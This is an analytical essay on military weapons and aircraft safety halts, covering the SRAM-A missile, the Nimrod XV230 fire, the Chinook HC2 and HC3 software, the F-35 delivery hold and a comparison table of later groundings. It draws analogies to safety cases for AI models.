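Supercomputers had become at least 100 times faster, and over the previous three years the laboratories had begun to simulate accidental detonations in three dimensions instead of two. The results showed that, for some warheads, the risk of unintended nuclear detonation was greater than scientists had believed. The panel kept its findings on individual weapons secret, so it is unclear whether the W69 was one of them. The calculations predated the publicity in June, and the panel wrote that the missile came off alert after "public disclosure of the safety concern".

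The SRAM-A's routine use was standing alert, so Cheney's order amounted to a grounding, with the studies as the condition for lifting it. The Air Force could still load the missile in a war. The panel thought the order did not go far enough, because crews would be handling the weapon in a crisis, when an accident was more likely and would do more harm.

The panel also said that anyone who claimed a weapon was safe should have to prove it, and not rely on a "lack of evidence that it is unsafe". The passage is mainly about approving new weapons, so it describes a standard for entering service. For weapons already in service, the panel made the weaker request that officials deal with concerns promptly.

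### A cheap missile to lose

In 1990 the bombers still had free-fall bombs and a longer-range cruise missile, available since 1982, that they could fire from well outside the reach of air defences, according to The War Zone's *B-52s Would Have Nuked Their Way Through Soviet Air Defenses*. The Berlin Wall had opened seven months before the order, and a surprise Soviet attack looked less likely than at any time since the SRAM-A entered service. The missile's successor, the SRAM-2, was still in development, although Stars and Stripes wrongly reported that some bombers already carried it. Replacement was years away because of operational, technical and budget limits, according to a declassified official report for 1989 held by The Black Vault.

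Livermore's new director, John Nuckolls, put the odds of an accident involving the missiles at much less than one in 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). Suppose an accident would detonate eight warheads and cost $4 billion to clean up, using the panel's lowest figure. At one in 100, the expected loss over whatever period Nuckolls had in mind would be $40 million, and on his estimate it would be much less. This leaves out cancer deaths and political damage, which might be the larger part of the loss. Still, by this calculation, withdrawal was justified only if keeping the missile on alert was worth very little, as it probably was by June 1990.

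The halt was not needed for the research either, because engineers could study the warhead just as well with the missiles on the bombers. Cheney gave up something of little value to remove a small chance of a very large loss.

The SRAM-A did not go back on alert. The administration cancelled the $2.2 billion SRAM-2 in September 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 1991), and the SRAM-A left service in 1993 (The Aviationist, *A Look Back at the AGM-69A Short-Range Attack Missile*, 2025).

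The directors' evidence did not lead Cheney to withdraw the Trident II, the Navy's new submarine missile. Its W88 warheads also contain conventional explosive, and they sit around a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate. The Drell panel worried that an accident while loading a submarine could set off both, and asked whether the Navy should redesign the missile. Cheney called the W88 safe on the day the directors testified. The risks were not equal, because a submarine missile faces such an accident only while crews are handling it, whereas an alert bomber sat fuelled day and night. But the military also had much more to lose by changing the Trident II, which was going to be a mainstay of the American deterrent. Insensitive explosive would have meant giving up range, explosive power or one warhead in eight. A later projection of the American stockpile published by the Federation of American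 Scientists still listed the Trident warheads as being without insensitive explosive.

### How the Nimrod's safety case missed a fire

The Royal Air Force (RAF) flew the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, from 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. It was Britain's worst loss of life in a single military incident since the Falklands War (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

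Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the wider causes on the government's behalf and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Its summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to a compartment next to a fuel tank. The compartment contained a duct that carried hot air from one engine to start another. Fuel pipes passed close by, and leaking fuel could collect at the bottom of the compartment, where the duct was. The fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on the duct.

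Designers created this hazard over 20 years. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added a cooling pack fed by the same hot air in about 1979, and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Each change may have looked reasonable, but together they put a source of fuel next to a source of heat.

The MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, was supposed to list the hazards, assess how severe and probable each was, and record the evidence that the risk was under control. The MOD team that managed the aircraft would then decide what to do about any remaining risk. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the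 independent adviser.

The list included the duct as hazard H73. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. According to Haddon-Cave, company staff deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from the MOD at meetings in 2004. QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The MOD team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 as tolerable. According to an account of the inquest reposted on an aircrew forum, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion*, the team leader, Air Commodore George Baber, admitted that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable" when it deserved a higher grade.

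An engineer checking the compartment for fire risks could have seen a hot duct beneath fuel pipes without making a difficult calculation. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the task as paperwork. He believed that competent work would have found the hazard and prevented the crash. If so, the Nimrod could have become a clear example of analysis leading to a halt or a repair before anyone died.

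The team was also dealing with cuts and heavier operations. In 1998 reviewers had warned that shrinking resources and rising demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, but critics dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The MOD's logistics organisation then had to cut its costs by 20% while the fleet took on work over Iraq and Afghanistan. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* treats these pressures as a significant cause of the crash, but not as an excuse for Baber and his colleagues. In November 2004, while they were completing the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

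### What the RAF stopped after the crash

The RAF did not ground the fleet after the crash. According to an anonymous post on the same forum, *Nimrod Airworthiness*, crews and mechanics instead stopped using the cooling pack, used the duct only to start engines on the ground, and inspected the fuel system every 30 days. If the list is accurate, the most probable source of ignition was no longer hot in flight. Osprey commanders did not have this option in 2023 because nobody knew what had cracked the gear.

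Air-to-air refuelling continued for more than a year. The MOD suspended it in November 2007 after a crew over Afghanistan found fuel in the bomb bay and made an emergency landing. A spokeswoman said that the fleet "has not been grounded", according to AFP's *Britain suspends mid-air refuelling of Nimrod planes* (2007).

The coroner recommended grounding the Nimrods until mechanics had finished certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk can meet that standard before every repair is complete, if the burden of grounding the aircraft in the meantime would far outweigh the safety gained.

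That reasoning, however, applied only until the end of March 2009. Technical experts advised that after 31 March the risk would stay acceptable only on aircraft with new hot-air ducts. The parts were late, but ministers did not extend the deadline. Almost 31 months after the crash, the UK Ministry of Defence (2009) grounded every Nimrod without the new parts and withdrew those overseas until early summer. The Engineer's *Nimrods grounded* reports that Bob Ainsworth, the armed forces minister, said other aircraft would cover the work with no effect on security, while an opposition spokesman called the decision an admission that the fleet had been unsafe for years.

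The 2009 halt came because somebody had set a deadline and a condition in advance, and the parts had not arrived by the deadline. No new accident forced it, but it is unlikely that anyone would have set the deadline without the deaths in 2006.

### What a clean record is worth

A long record without disaster, which defenders of both systems could cite, is weak evidence of safety. The Drell panel found that no American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since 1968, but warned against letting a "successful—and lucky" record justify leaving things alone. Even if the chance of such an accident had been one in 50 every year, the chance of getting through those 22 years without one would have been about 64%.

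The Nimrod's safety record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft had changed. Permanent air-to-air refuelling dated from about 1989, so by the meeting of August 2004 the fleet had flown with the complete hazard for about 15 years, not 30. If the chance of losing an aircraft this way had been one in 20 each year, the fleet would still have had a 46% chance of reaching that meeting without such a loss.

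The warnings about the SRAM-A met much more resistance than the reassurance about the Nimrod. The Air Force disputed the laboratory directors' case, the Joint Chiefs reviewed the missile, and the Energy Department wanted another study before deciding. An adviser let the Nimrod's safety case through without having read the underlying reports. It is natural for a busy organisation to resist alarming findings more, since they oblige people to change their plans. Mistaken reassurances therefore tend to last longer than mistaken warnings, and the same could happen with a safety case for an AI model.

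Both inquiries recommended having people with less at stake do the checking. The Drell panel noted that the armed service using a weapon chaired the existing safety groups, and that most members were officers of that service or civilians who reported to it. It proposed a "red team" for each nuclear weapon, which would include no one from the weapon's developers and could take unresolved disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. Haddon-Cave (2009) made 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* and welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of them. They included an independent airworthiness authority and the system of duty holders that Britain still uses.

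## Software that could not be verified: two Chinook fleets and the F-35

The Nimrod's safety case missed a hazard that engineers could have seen. In 1993, by contrast, British engineers closely examined the engine-control software of a rebuilt Chinook, a twin-rotor transport helicopter, and concluded that they could not verify it. They had no crash or cracked part as evidence of a fault, only code that their methods could not check. That makes the Chinook the closest military precedent for an AI model whose alignment nobody can establish. The Royal Air Force flew the helicopter anyway. A few years later the MOD kept eight other new Chinooks out of service for most of a decade because of their software, and from July 2023 the Pentagon refused for a year to accept new F-35s whose software was unfinished.

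### Why software has no failure rate

Gears wear out, and engineers can estimate how often a type of gear will crack from how many have cracked in a given number of hours. Software does not wear out, and every copy in a fleet is identical, so a flaw is present in every aircraft from the first flight. It has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and that combination will cause the same error in any of the aircraft.

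Computer Weekly's *The Chinook accident in 1989* describes an earlier version of the Chinook's software failing like this in a ground test. One of an engine's two speed sensors had already registered a problem when testers disconnected the other to imitate damage from small-arms fire. With no signal from either, the software should have frozen the fuel supply. Instead it calculated that the engine had slowed down and sent more fuel. The rotors reached up to 140% of their normal speed, causing millions of pounds' worth of damage. Nothing in the engine had broken beforehand, and the flaw could have stayed hidden through any number of flight hours with one good sensor.

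The closest equivalent to a failure rate for software is how often flying produces the combinations of conditions that make it fail, which changes with the weather, the mission and the state of the sensors. Testers could try to estimate this rate by running the system in realistic conditions for long enough. If the true rate is r failures an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is about e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in T hours can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T. Showing with that confidence that a fault would cause fewer than one crash per million hours takes about three million hours without a crash.

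Scientists at Boscombe Down, the MOD's aircraft test centre, made this point about the Chinook in 1993. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) reports that the software had been tested for under 100 hours, which the scientists considered too little by a factor of 100,000. By that estimate, it needed roughly ten million hours of testing. If each of the RAF's 32 rebuilt Chinooks flew 300 hours a year, an assumed figure, the fleet would need about a thousand years to fly that long.

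A second engine offers less protection than it seems. Unlike the paired switches in newer nuclear warheads, two engines running the same program cannot be assumed to fail independently. An input that causes one control computer to fail may reach the other in the same second. If each engine had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of losing both could therefore be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

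The US Department of Defense deals with this problem in MIL-STD-882E, the standard that contains the risk matrix. For software, engineers replace the probability letter with a rating of how much control the software has over a hazard. The scale runs from category 1, where the software acts on dangerous hardware and nothing else can intervene in time, to category 5, where the software does not affect safety. Combining the category with the severity of the possible accident gives a criticality index, which determines the "level of rigour", or how much checking the developers must do. The standard also specifies the risk level that engineers must record if they leave this work unfinished.

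| Criticality index | Work required | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
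| 5 | None | Not a safety matter |

Under this scheme, engineers who have not analysed the code of a system with an index of 1 must record its risk as High, not as unknown or zero, even if they have found nothing wrong. The program manager must then pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the High risk. The standard does not forbid anyone to use the system, but it prevents people from treating a lack of assurance as a low risk.

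The standard dates from 2012 and did not bind the British in 1993, but the Chinook's software is easy to classify under it. The software continuously set the fuel flow to the engines, and an error could have killed everyone aboard, so its index is 1 even if some independent safeguard had time to intervene. The risk would have been High until somebody finished analysing the code.

### The Chinook HC2 and the 18%

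In 1990 the MOD gave Boeing a £143 million contract to rebuild its 32 Chinook HC1s as a new version, the HC2, according to *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) by the National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public spending watchdog. The rebuild replaced a largely mechanical fuel control with a Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC) for each engine. A computer uses sensor readings to work out how much fuel the engine needs, and a mechanical unit delivers the fuel. If the computer's main mode fails, a backup mode takes over, which on the HC2 also depended on software.

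The rebuild changed so much that the MOD treated the HC2 as a new type, which needed its own airworthiness certificate. Boscombe Down ran the trials, which cost about £1 million. Roughly a tenth of that went on static code analysis, in which specialists examine a program without running it, looking for logical errors, code that can never execute and departures from the specification. Boscombe Down hired a software company, EDS-Scicon, to do this in the summer of 1993.

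EDS-Scicon sorted the anomalies it found into four categories, with category 1 the most serious. Its specialists expected well-written software to contain few or no category 1 anomalies and only a small number in category 2. After examining 18% of the lines of code, they had found 21 in category 1 and 154 in category 2. If the rest had anomalies at the same rate, the whole program would have contained about 117 in category 1 and 856 in category 2.

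They stopped there because the way the manufacturer had written the software made it unsuitable for full checking by this method. The MOD then ended the contract, reasoning that static code analysis was Boscombe Down's own policy and that no defence standard required it. The manufacturers reviewed the anomalies and said they were undesirable but did not affect airworthiness. In October EDS-Scicon proposed rewriting part of the software so that the analysis could continue, but the MOD refused, as Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, shows.

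The MOD later told Parliament that the contractor had made 485 observations, none of them safety critical, and that most concerned errors in the documentation. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* gives a different breakdown of about 240 anomalies in the main control mode, 80 in the backup and 150 in the documents that should trace each piece of code to its purpose. Some anomalies in the first two groups may also have been mismatches between code and paperwork, so both accounts could be true. But poor documentation is itself a safety problem when checkers need it to work out what the code should do.

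Boscombe Down told the MOD in October 1993 that it could not recommend releasing the HC2, because of the "unquantifiable risk associated with the unverifiable nature of the FADEC software". It considered a rewrite of the software essential. Its staff objected only to the lack of assurance, since nobody could say how large the risk was. They did not predict a crash or claim to have found a fault that would cause one.

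They also recognised that the RAF might need the helicopter before anyone rewrote the software, and suggested ways to limit the harm. Sir Donald Spiers, the official responsible, adopted their suggestions when he issued an interim release on 9 November 1993, and the RAF issued its own release shortly afterwards. The most important restriction capped the helicopter's total weight at 18,000 kilograms, the most it could weigh and still fly normally on one engine. Crews also had to make extra checks before flight and land as soon as possible if an engine switched to backup mode by itself.

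The weight cap left the HC2 able to carry 26.5% less than the RAF required, but 90% of operations fell within the cap. In March 1994 the MOD relaxed it for loads slung beneath the helicopter, which a crew could drop in an emergency. The cap was a sensible precaution against unverified software, and it covered the failure of one engine, but it did little about a fault that shut down both or drove the rotors too fast.

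### The test centre stops flying

Over the following months, some of the HC2's engines malfunctioned. Boscombe Down stopped its own HC2 flying from 7 March to 20 April 1994, according to the campaigning website *Chinook ZD576 Mull of Kintyre 2 June 1994*, and again on 1 June. An internal memo from its helicopter test squadron, dated 2 June and reproduced in Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash* (2009), explains the second halt.

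The squadron listed two engines that had shut down when someone selected the backup mode and one that had accelerated out of control. Until then every such incident had happened on the ground, but now an HC2 had suffered a serious malfunction in ordinary flight, which overheated an engine at least three times and damaged its turbine. Investigators had recorded some of the earlier incidents as "no fault found", which the squadron said it would no longer accept. As a condition of release, it required a clear explanation of the faults and corrective action.

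In the memo, the squadron conceded that the actual risk had not changed since the trials began, because nobody had altered the engine-control system. But it now knew more about the risk, which had been unquantifiable in 1993 and was now "much more clearly defined", and it judged that risk unacceptable. About seven months after the helicopter entered service, the squadron had evidence of danger, where before it had only lacked assurance.

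The test squadron thought ordinary crews were probably in more danger than its own, because test pilots could choose flights that avoided the worst conditions. It therefore wanted Boscombe Down to recommend, in the strongest terms, that the RAF also stop flying the HC2. The squadron's pilots once refused to make a 12-minute flight to the RAF base at Odiham, so an RAF pilot had to drive over to collect the helicopter, according to Computer Weekly's *Top Chinook test pilot reveals unease over engine software*.

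The RAF kept flying, as it was formally entitled to do. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) explains that test centres often suspend flying while manufacturers resolve a problem, and that a suspension does not cancel the clearance that operational crews fly under. Boscombe Down resumed its trials in October 1994, after the manufacturers had answered its outstanding questions, and asked for no new limits.

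Stopping HC2 flights would also have carried risks. The RAF had moved most troop journeys in Northern Ireland into helicopters in 1988, after terrorists attacked an Army bus. Sending soldiers back to the roads would have exposed them to a danger that had already killed others. The older HC1s could not simply take over, because Boeing was rebuilding them one after another into HC2s and returning them late. Campaign4Change, a website that has followed the case, reports that a senior RAF officer drafted a memo a few days after 2 June that contrasted the test centre's "ongoing stance" with the efforts of the front line.

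### The loss of ZD576

On the evening of 2 June 1994, the date on the test squadron's memo, an HC2, serial number ZD576, flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in western Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. The four crew were taking 25 police, Army and civilian members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community to a conference near Inverness. The helicopter had reached its unit two days earlier and had flown only 57 hours since its rebuild. One of its pilots had asked to take an HC1 instead, according to Computer Weekly.

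Nobody has ever shown that the software caused the crash. The helicopter carried no voice or data recorder, and fire damaged most of the wreckage. The engineering investigator, Tony Cable, found signs that both engines were working normally when the helicopter hit the ground. He found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. He also said he could not positively verify that the helicopter had been in working order. The crew had been flying fast towards the hill, which was covered by low cloud.

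One engine's control unit held a fault code, E5, the same code that the unit in the 1989 ground test was showing before the engine ran away. The other unit was too badly damaged to read. According to Hansard (2001), the MOD said that the code recorded a "soft fault", which could not affect safe operation, at some point in the unit's life. A 5% discrepancy between the two speed sensors or an ordinary switch of power supply could have set the code, so it is weak evidence.

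The RAF's board of inquiry thought the crew had most probably chosen too shallow a climb to clear the hill, but did not find them negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed the board's report found the pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, grossly negligent, although RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The dispute over the software became part of a long campaign to clear the two men.

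A Scottish court inquiry in 1996 could not determine the cause of the crash. In 1998 the Commons Defence Committee, which did not try to determine the cause, found that the HC2 fleet seemed reasonably safe and reliable but wanted the MOD to settle the software's approval promptly. In November 2000 the Public Accounts Committee called the negligence finding unjustified and the MOD's assurances about the software unconvincing, and it criticised the MOD for accepting the system without independent verification. In 2002 a House of Lords committee concluded that nobody had proved the pilots were at fault. It could not rule out an engine surge caused by the control system, according to Computer Weekly's *Victory! Lords confirm CW stand*.

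The MOD did not change its position. A minister told Parliament that the board's report contained nothing to connect the accident with the engine controls, and that no Chinook accident in RAF service had come from a malfunction of the control units (Hansard, 2000). The MOD denied to the Public Accounts Committee that its acceptance process had been flawed, and said that the HC2 had arrived on time, under budget and with more lifting capacity than the RAF had asked for. It told the Lords that the theories of technical failure were implausible given the known facts.

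These replies deal mainly with what caused the crash. Boscombe Down's objection would have been just as valid if ZD576 had not crashed, and clearing the software of blame for one accident does not verify it. Conversely, campaigners who cite the 21 category 1 anomalies have shown that the MOD took a risk it could not measure, but not that anyone died as a result. The Register (2010), which was sceptical of the campaign, noted that the test centre's documents show only that its staff did not think the system had been proven safe.

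Philip and colleagues recommended in 2011 that the MOD set aside the negligence verdict because the evidence left room for doubt. Liam Fox, then defence secretary, accepted the recommendation. He told the Commons that the exact cause of the crash would never be known and that the review did not support claims of a cover-up, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011). He has since told Channel 4 News that the MOD may have misled him and the reviewers.

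### How the HC2 won full approval

Later in 1994 the manufacturer changed the software in nine ways. A minister explained in Hansard (2001) that one change stored the position of a pilot's engine lever in memory to prevent an engine from shutting down, and another filtered the engine's speed readings. Analysts then checked the new version with two other methods, one that looks for unintended paths through a system and one that traces each requirement into the code. In September 1998, nearly five years after the interim release, the MOD issued a full release and removed the weight cap.

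In 1998 a minister told the Defence Committee that statistical analysis of the HC2's operation had supported the higher weight. When asked about the software's reliability in 1997, the MOD cited about 0.4 control system failures per thousand flying hours, well below the contract's target of 1.1 (Hansard, 1997).

That figure is useful to a maintenance officer, but it does not address Boscombe Down's concern. It counts every kind of failure in the whole system, most of them presumably harmless, and a fault that would bring down a helicopter once in a million hours would barely affect it. The Register's claim that later service had "conclusively proven" the system safe is weak for a similar reason. The record since 1994 comes mostly from the changed software, so it cannot be used to judge how dangerous the version in ZD576 was.

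The MOD had also relied heavily on the manufacturer's word. Computer Weekly pointed out to the Public Accounts Committee that the MOD accepted Textron Lycoming's assurances about the software while challenging the company's assurances in arbitration that was then secret. It was reasonable to ask the manufacturer, which knew its code best, but the checkers had disagreed with it, and the MOD had ended the only independent examination less than a fifth of the way through.

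### Eight Chinooks in storage

In 1995, while the HC2 was flying under its weight cap, the MOD ordered 14 more Chinooks. It had Boeing modify eight of them for special operations as the HC3, at a cost of about £259 million, according to 4NI's *MoD Chinook affair is a gold standard cock up says chairman*. Boeing delivered the eight in 2001, but the RAF could not use them because the software behind their cockpit displays and navigation equipment fell short of British airworthiness requirements.

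The MOD had not shown that this software was dangerous, but its engineers could not demonstrate that it met their standard. The Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) attributed the problem to the purchase contract, which did not give the MOD access to the source code, the readable text of the programs. EDS-Scicon had at least been able to read 18% of the HC2's engine code.

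In 2004 the HC3s could fly only on limited trials, in clear weather and above 500 feet, according to an NAO study reported in Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004). Special forces need to fly low and at night, so the helicopters were no use to them under these limits. Fixing them was expected to cost another £127 million, with entry into service in 2007. The MOD then spent years on a plan to make the HC3s usable, called Fix to Field, before abandoning it for a simpler project called Reversion.

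Reversion meant converting the HC3s to the HC2 standard. The NAO's 2008 report, summarised in its *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters*, found that the MOD would not have needed Reversion if it had moved faster on Fix to Field. By then the eight helicopters had cost £422 million, or almost £53 million each, according to The Independent. In *MoD responds to NAO report on Chinook MK3 helicopters* (2008), Baroness Taylor, the minister for defence equipment, defended Reversion as the quickest way to get more Chinooks to Afghanistan. The first converted helicopter made its test flight in July 2009, about eight years after delivery.

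The MOD never verified the original cockpit software. It got the helicopters into use by replacing that software with equipment built to the HC2 standard, which it already trusted. Boscombe Down had refused to recommend the HC2 in 1993, but by 2008 the HC2 had 14 more years of flying behind it and revised engine software.

While the HC3s were in storage, special forces crews were still at risk, because they flew HC2s with a bolt-on night-flying package that made the helicopters harder to handle. Senior helicopter commanders told the NAO that the package was among their top safety concerns, and the Public Accounts Committee questioned whether the MOD should be accepting the risk. The MOD accepted this known hazard, which crews could train for, but would not accept software in which no fault had been identified. That may have been the right choice, but nobody could have shown it by comparing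 the two risks numerically, because the risk from the HC3's software had not been quantified.

### A year without new F-35s

The American F-35 fighter is the most recent aircraft to be held up by software. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, began fitting new jets with Technology Refresh 3, an upgrade that includes a more powerful central computer, more memory and a new cockpit display. The upgrade's software was late and unstable. GAO reported in 2024 that some test pilots had to restart their radar and electronic warfare systems in flight.

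In July 2023 the Pentagon's F-35 program office stopped accepting jets with the new equipment. Lockheed Martin kept building them and parked them. The program office would lift the hold only when the software gave the jets the combat capability their users expected, so its main concern was combat performance rather than safety. The F-35 is therefore a weaker parallel than the Chinook on safety, but it is a good example of a buyer requiring a supplier to finish the evidence before delivery.

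The condition held until July 2024, when the program office began accepting jets with a cut-down version of the software, good enough for training but not for combat. The government held back about $5 million from the payment for each aircraft until Lockheed Martin supplied the rest of the software. That was roughly 6% of the price of the Air Force's version of the jet, enough to give the company a reason to finish the work without leaving it short of the money to do so. Officials expected combat capability in 2025.

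When the program office relented, it replaced its refusal to accept the new jets with a restriction on their use. It had good reason to, since pilots and mechanics could learn on the jets before the combat software arrived, and the squadrons due to receive them had been waiting for a year. Older F-35s had kept flying with their earlier computers and software, so the refusal had never taken an aircraft away from a squadron.

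### Who relied on the aircraft, and who had to prove what

| | Chinook HC2 | Chinook HC3 | F-35 with the new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relied on it at the time of the decision | RAF squadrons giving up their HC1s, and troops in Northern Ireland | Nobody yet | Nobody yet, since older F-35s still flew |
| Who had to prove the case | In practice, the test centre that doubted it | The MOD and Boeing | Lockheed Martin |
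| Use in the meantime | Operations, with limits | Limited trials, then storage | None for a year, then training |
| What ended the limits or the wait | Revised software, new analysis and flying experience | Conversion to a cockpit the MOD trusted | Partial software and withheld payments |

In these cases, officials kept unverified software out of service more readily than they withdrew it. On paper, the HC2 was also a new type that had to meet the entry threshold, but the RAF had been sending its HC1s to America for conversion to HC2s since before the verification began. By October 1993, if the MOD had refused to let the HC2 into service, it would have taken helicopters away from squadrons that were already short of them, just as a grounding would. Boscombe Down's doubts led to a weight limit on the HC2, though the same doubts would have kept the HC3 in storage.

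The HC3 case suggests that reliance matters separately from need. By 2008, soldiers in Afghanistan badly needed helicopters, and the lack of eight Chinooks was a serious shortfall. A commander following the rule p × L > C would have counted that shortfall fully in C, whether or not the helicopters had ever flown on operations. The MOD still did not relax its standard. Officials seem to have found it easier to keep the HC3s in storage than to withdraw helicopters that a unit already had.

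Other explanations also fit. The Public Accounts Committee criticised the MOD over the HC2's software in 2000, a year before Boeing delivered the HC3s, and officials may have become stricter as a result. The HC2's manufacturer had reviewed a list of specific anomalies and vouched for the software, but without the HC3's source code, the MOD had no comparable list for anyone to review. With the F-35, the Pentagon could withhold money, a threat that works best before delivery. Three cases are too few to separate these causes from reliance, and the causes probably reinforced one another.

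The timing of the code analysis did most to weaken the test centre's position in 1993. The MOD signed the contract in 1990 and commissioned the analysis three years later, at a cost of about £100,000, less than a thousandth of the contract's value. If it had paid for the analysis before the first HC1 left for conversion, it could have demanded a rewrite while the RAF still had its old helicopters to fly.

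## Triggers, lengths and terms of return compared

The Chinook and F-35 decisions mostly concerned aircraft that were still entering service. Aircraft already in squadrons are harder to give up, and commanders who did so went without them for between five days and more than five months. Two more American halts, of the F-15 fighter and the B-2 bomber, are useful to compare because the Air Force found out what had broken in both.

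### The F-15 and the B-2

On 2 November 2007 an F-15C built in 1980 broke apart over Missouri during a training flight. The pilot ejected and survived. The next day the Air Force grounded all of its roughly 700 F-15s, including the newer F-15E, which was then flying combat missions over Afghanistan. Lt. Gen. Gary North, who commanded air forces in the region, said the two versions shared much of the same structure, as Michael Sirak reported in Defense Daily.

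The F-15Es began to return on 13 November, after mechanics had spent about 13 hours on each jet checking its hydraulic lines and the bay that holds its environmental control system, according to *F-15s return to the air* (Ingalsbe, 2007). The older models followed over the next week. On 21 November Gen. John Corley, head of Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighters, told crews in a message that the cause was still under investigation (reposted as *Entire F-15 fleet returning to flight*, 2007).

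Six days later, laboratory analysis of the wreck pointed to the longerons, long beams that run along the fuselage. Inspectors had also just found cracks in the same area on two other F-15Cs. Corley grounded the A to D models again on 28 November (Air Combat Command, *F-15 A-D models ordered to stand down for additional inspections*, 2007). The first inspections had included only a general check of the longerons, so for about a week crews had been flying older F-15s that had passed a check not designed to find the flaw.

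The second halt ended in two stages. On 8 January 2008 the command cleared about 60% of the older F-15s, whose longerons matched the blueprints (Air Combat Command, 2008). Each of the rest had at least one longeron that did not match. Engineers drew up a separate inspection for each of these aircraft, and in mid-February the command released another 149, provided they passed (Air Combat Command, *ACC issues latest release from stand down for F-15s*, 2008). Only nine of the 438 aircraft had cracks, and those stayed on the ground. FlightGlobal traced the cracks to places where the manufacturer had machined the metal too thin or left it rough.

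On 10 December 2022, one of the Air Force's 20 B-2 stealth bombers lost hydraulic pressure while approaching Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. A main landing gear collapsed on touchdown, the left wing dragged along the runway and two fuel tanks exploded. Nobody was hurt, but the damage came to more than $300 million. Investigators blamed a failed hydraulic coupling and found that the landing gear's design had let it unlock during the emergency landing, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC releases accident report for December 2022 B-2A mishap*.

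The command, which runs the bomber force, stopped B-2 flights the same day. It lifted the order on 18 May 2023, and the first bomber flew four days later.

### Eleven halts in one table

Each halt in the table runs from the order that stopped flying to the order that allowed it again. The table includes the Army's halt to Apache attack helicopter training flights, which lasted a few days in August 2026. It also includes two halts that followed symptoms in pilots that nobody could explain: the Air Force's grounding of the F-22 in 2011 and the Navy's halt to flights of its T-45 training jets in 2017.

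| Halt | Trigger | Days from trigger to halt | Length | Cause known at return? | Limits afterwards | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM-A, 1990 | Laboratory directors' testimony | 16 | Permanent | Hazard known throughout | Never returned | Bombs and cruise missiles |
| Chinook HC2, 1994 (test flights only) | Engine malfunctions | Unclear | 4 to 5 months | Manufacturers had answered the questions | No new ones | RAF fleet kept flying |
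| F-15, first halt, 2007 | Break-up in flight | 1 | 10 days for the F-15E, up to 18 for older models | No | None | Bombers and carrier aircraft |
| F-15A–D, second halt, 2007–08 | Laboratory finding | 1 | 41 days for most, 80 for the rest | Yes | Crack check every 400 flying hours | F-15E and other fighters |
| Nimrod, 2009 | Missed deadline for new ducts | 0 | Until each aircraft had the parts | Yes | None tied to this halt | Other aircraft |
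| F-22, 2011 | Pilots falling ill | No single date | About 4½ months | No | Extra monitoring and inspections | Older fighters |
| T-45, 2017 | Instructors refusing to fly | Under a week | About 12 days | No | Low altitude, without the onboard oxygen system | None |
| B-2, 2022–23 | Landing gear collapse | 0 | 159 days | Yes | None | None for its heaviest bomb |
| V-22, 2023–24 | Fatal crash | 7 | 93 days | No | Stay within 30 minutes of a landing spot | C-2A and helicopters |
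| V-22, 2024 (partial) | Gear failure in flight | 30 | Until hour check or upgrade | Suspected | Extra controls on newer gearboxes | Rest of the fleet |
| Apache, 2026 (training only) | Fatal crash | 2 | 5 days | No | None announced | Combat units kept flying |

The table omits the Chinook HC3s and the F-35s with new computers because their buyers never let them into normal use.

The number of deaths does not explain how long the groundings lasted. The Apache was grounded for five days after two people died, and the B-2 for 159 days after an accident that hurt nobody. A B-2 is far harder to replace than an Apache, so in the rule p × L > C, L was very large. C was smaller than it looked, because the Air Force had kept the option of using the bomber in a crisis, so in peacetime the grounding mainly interrupted training.

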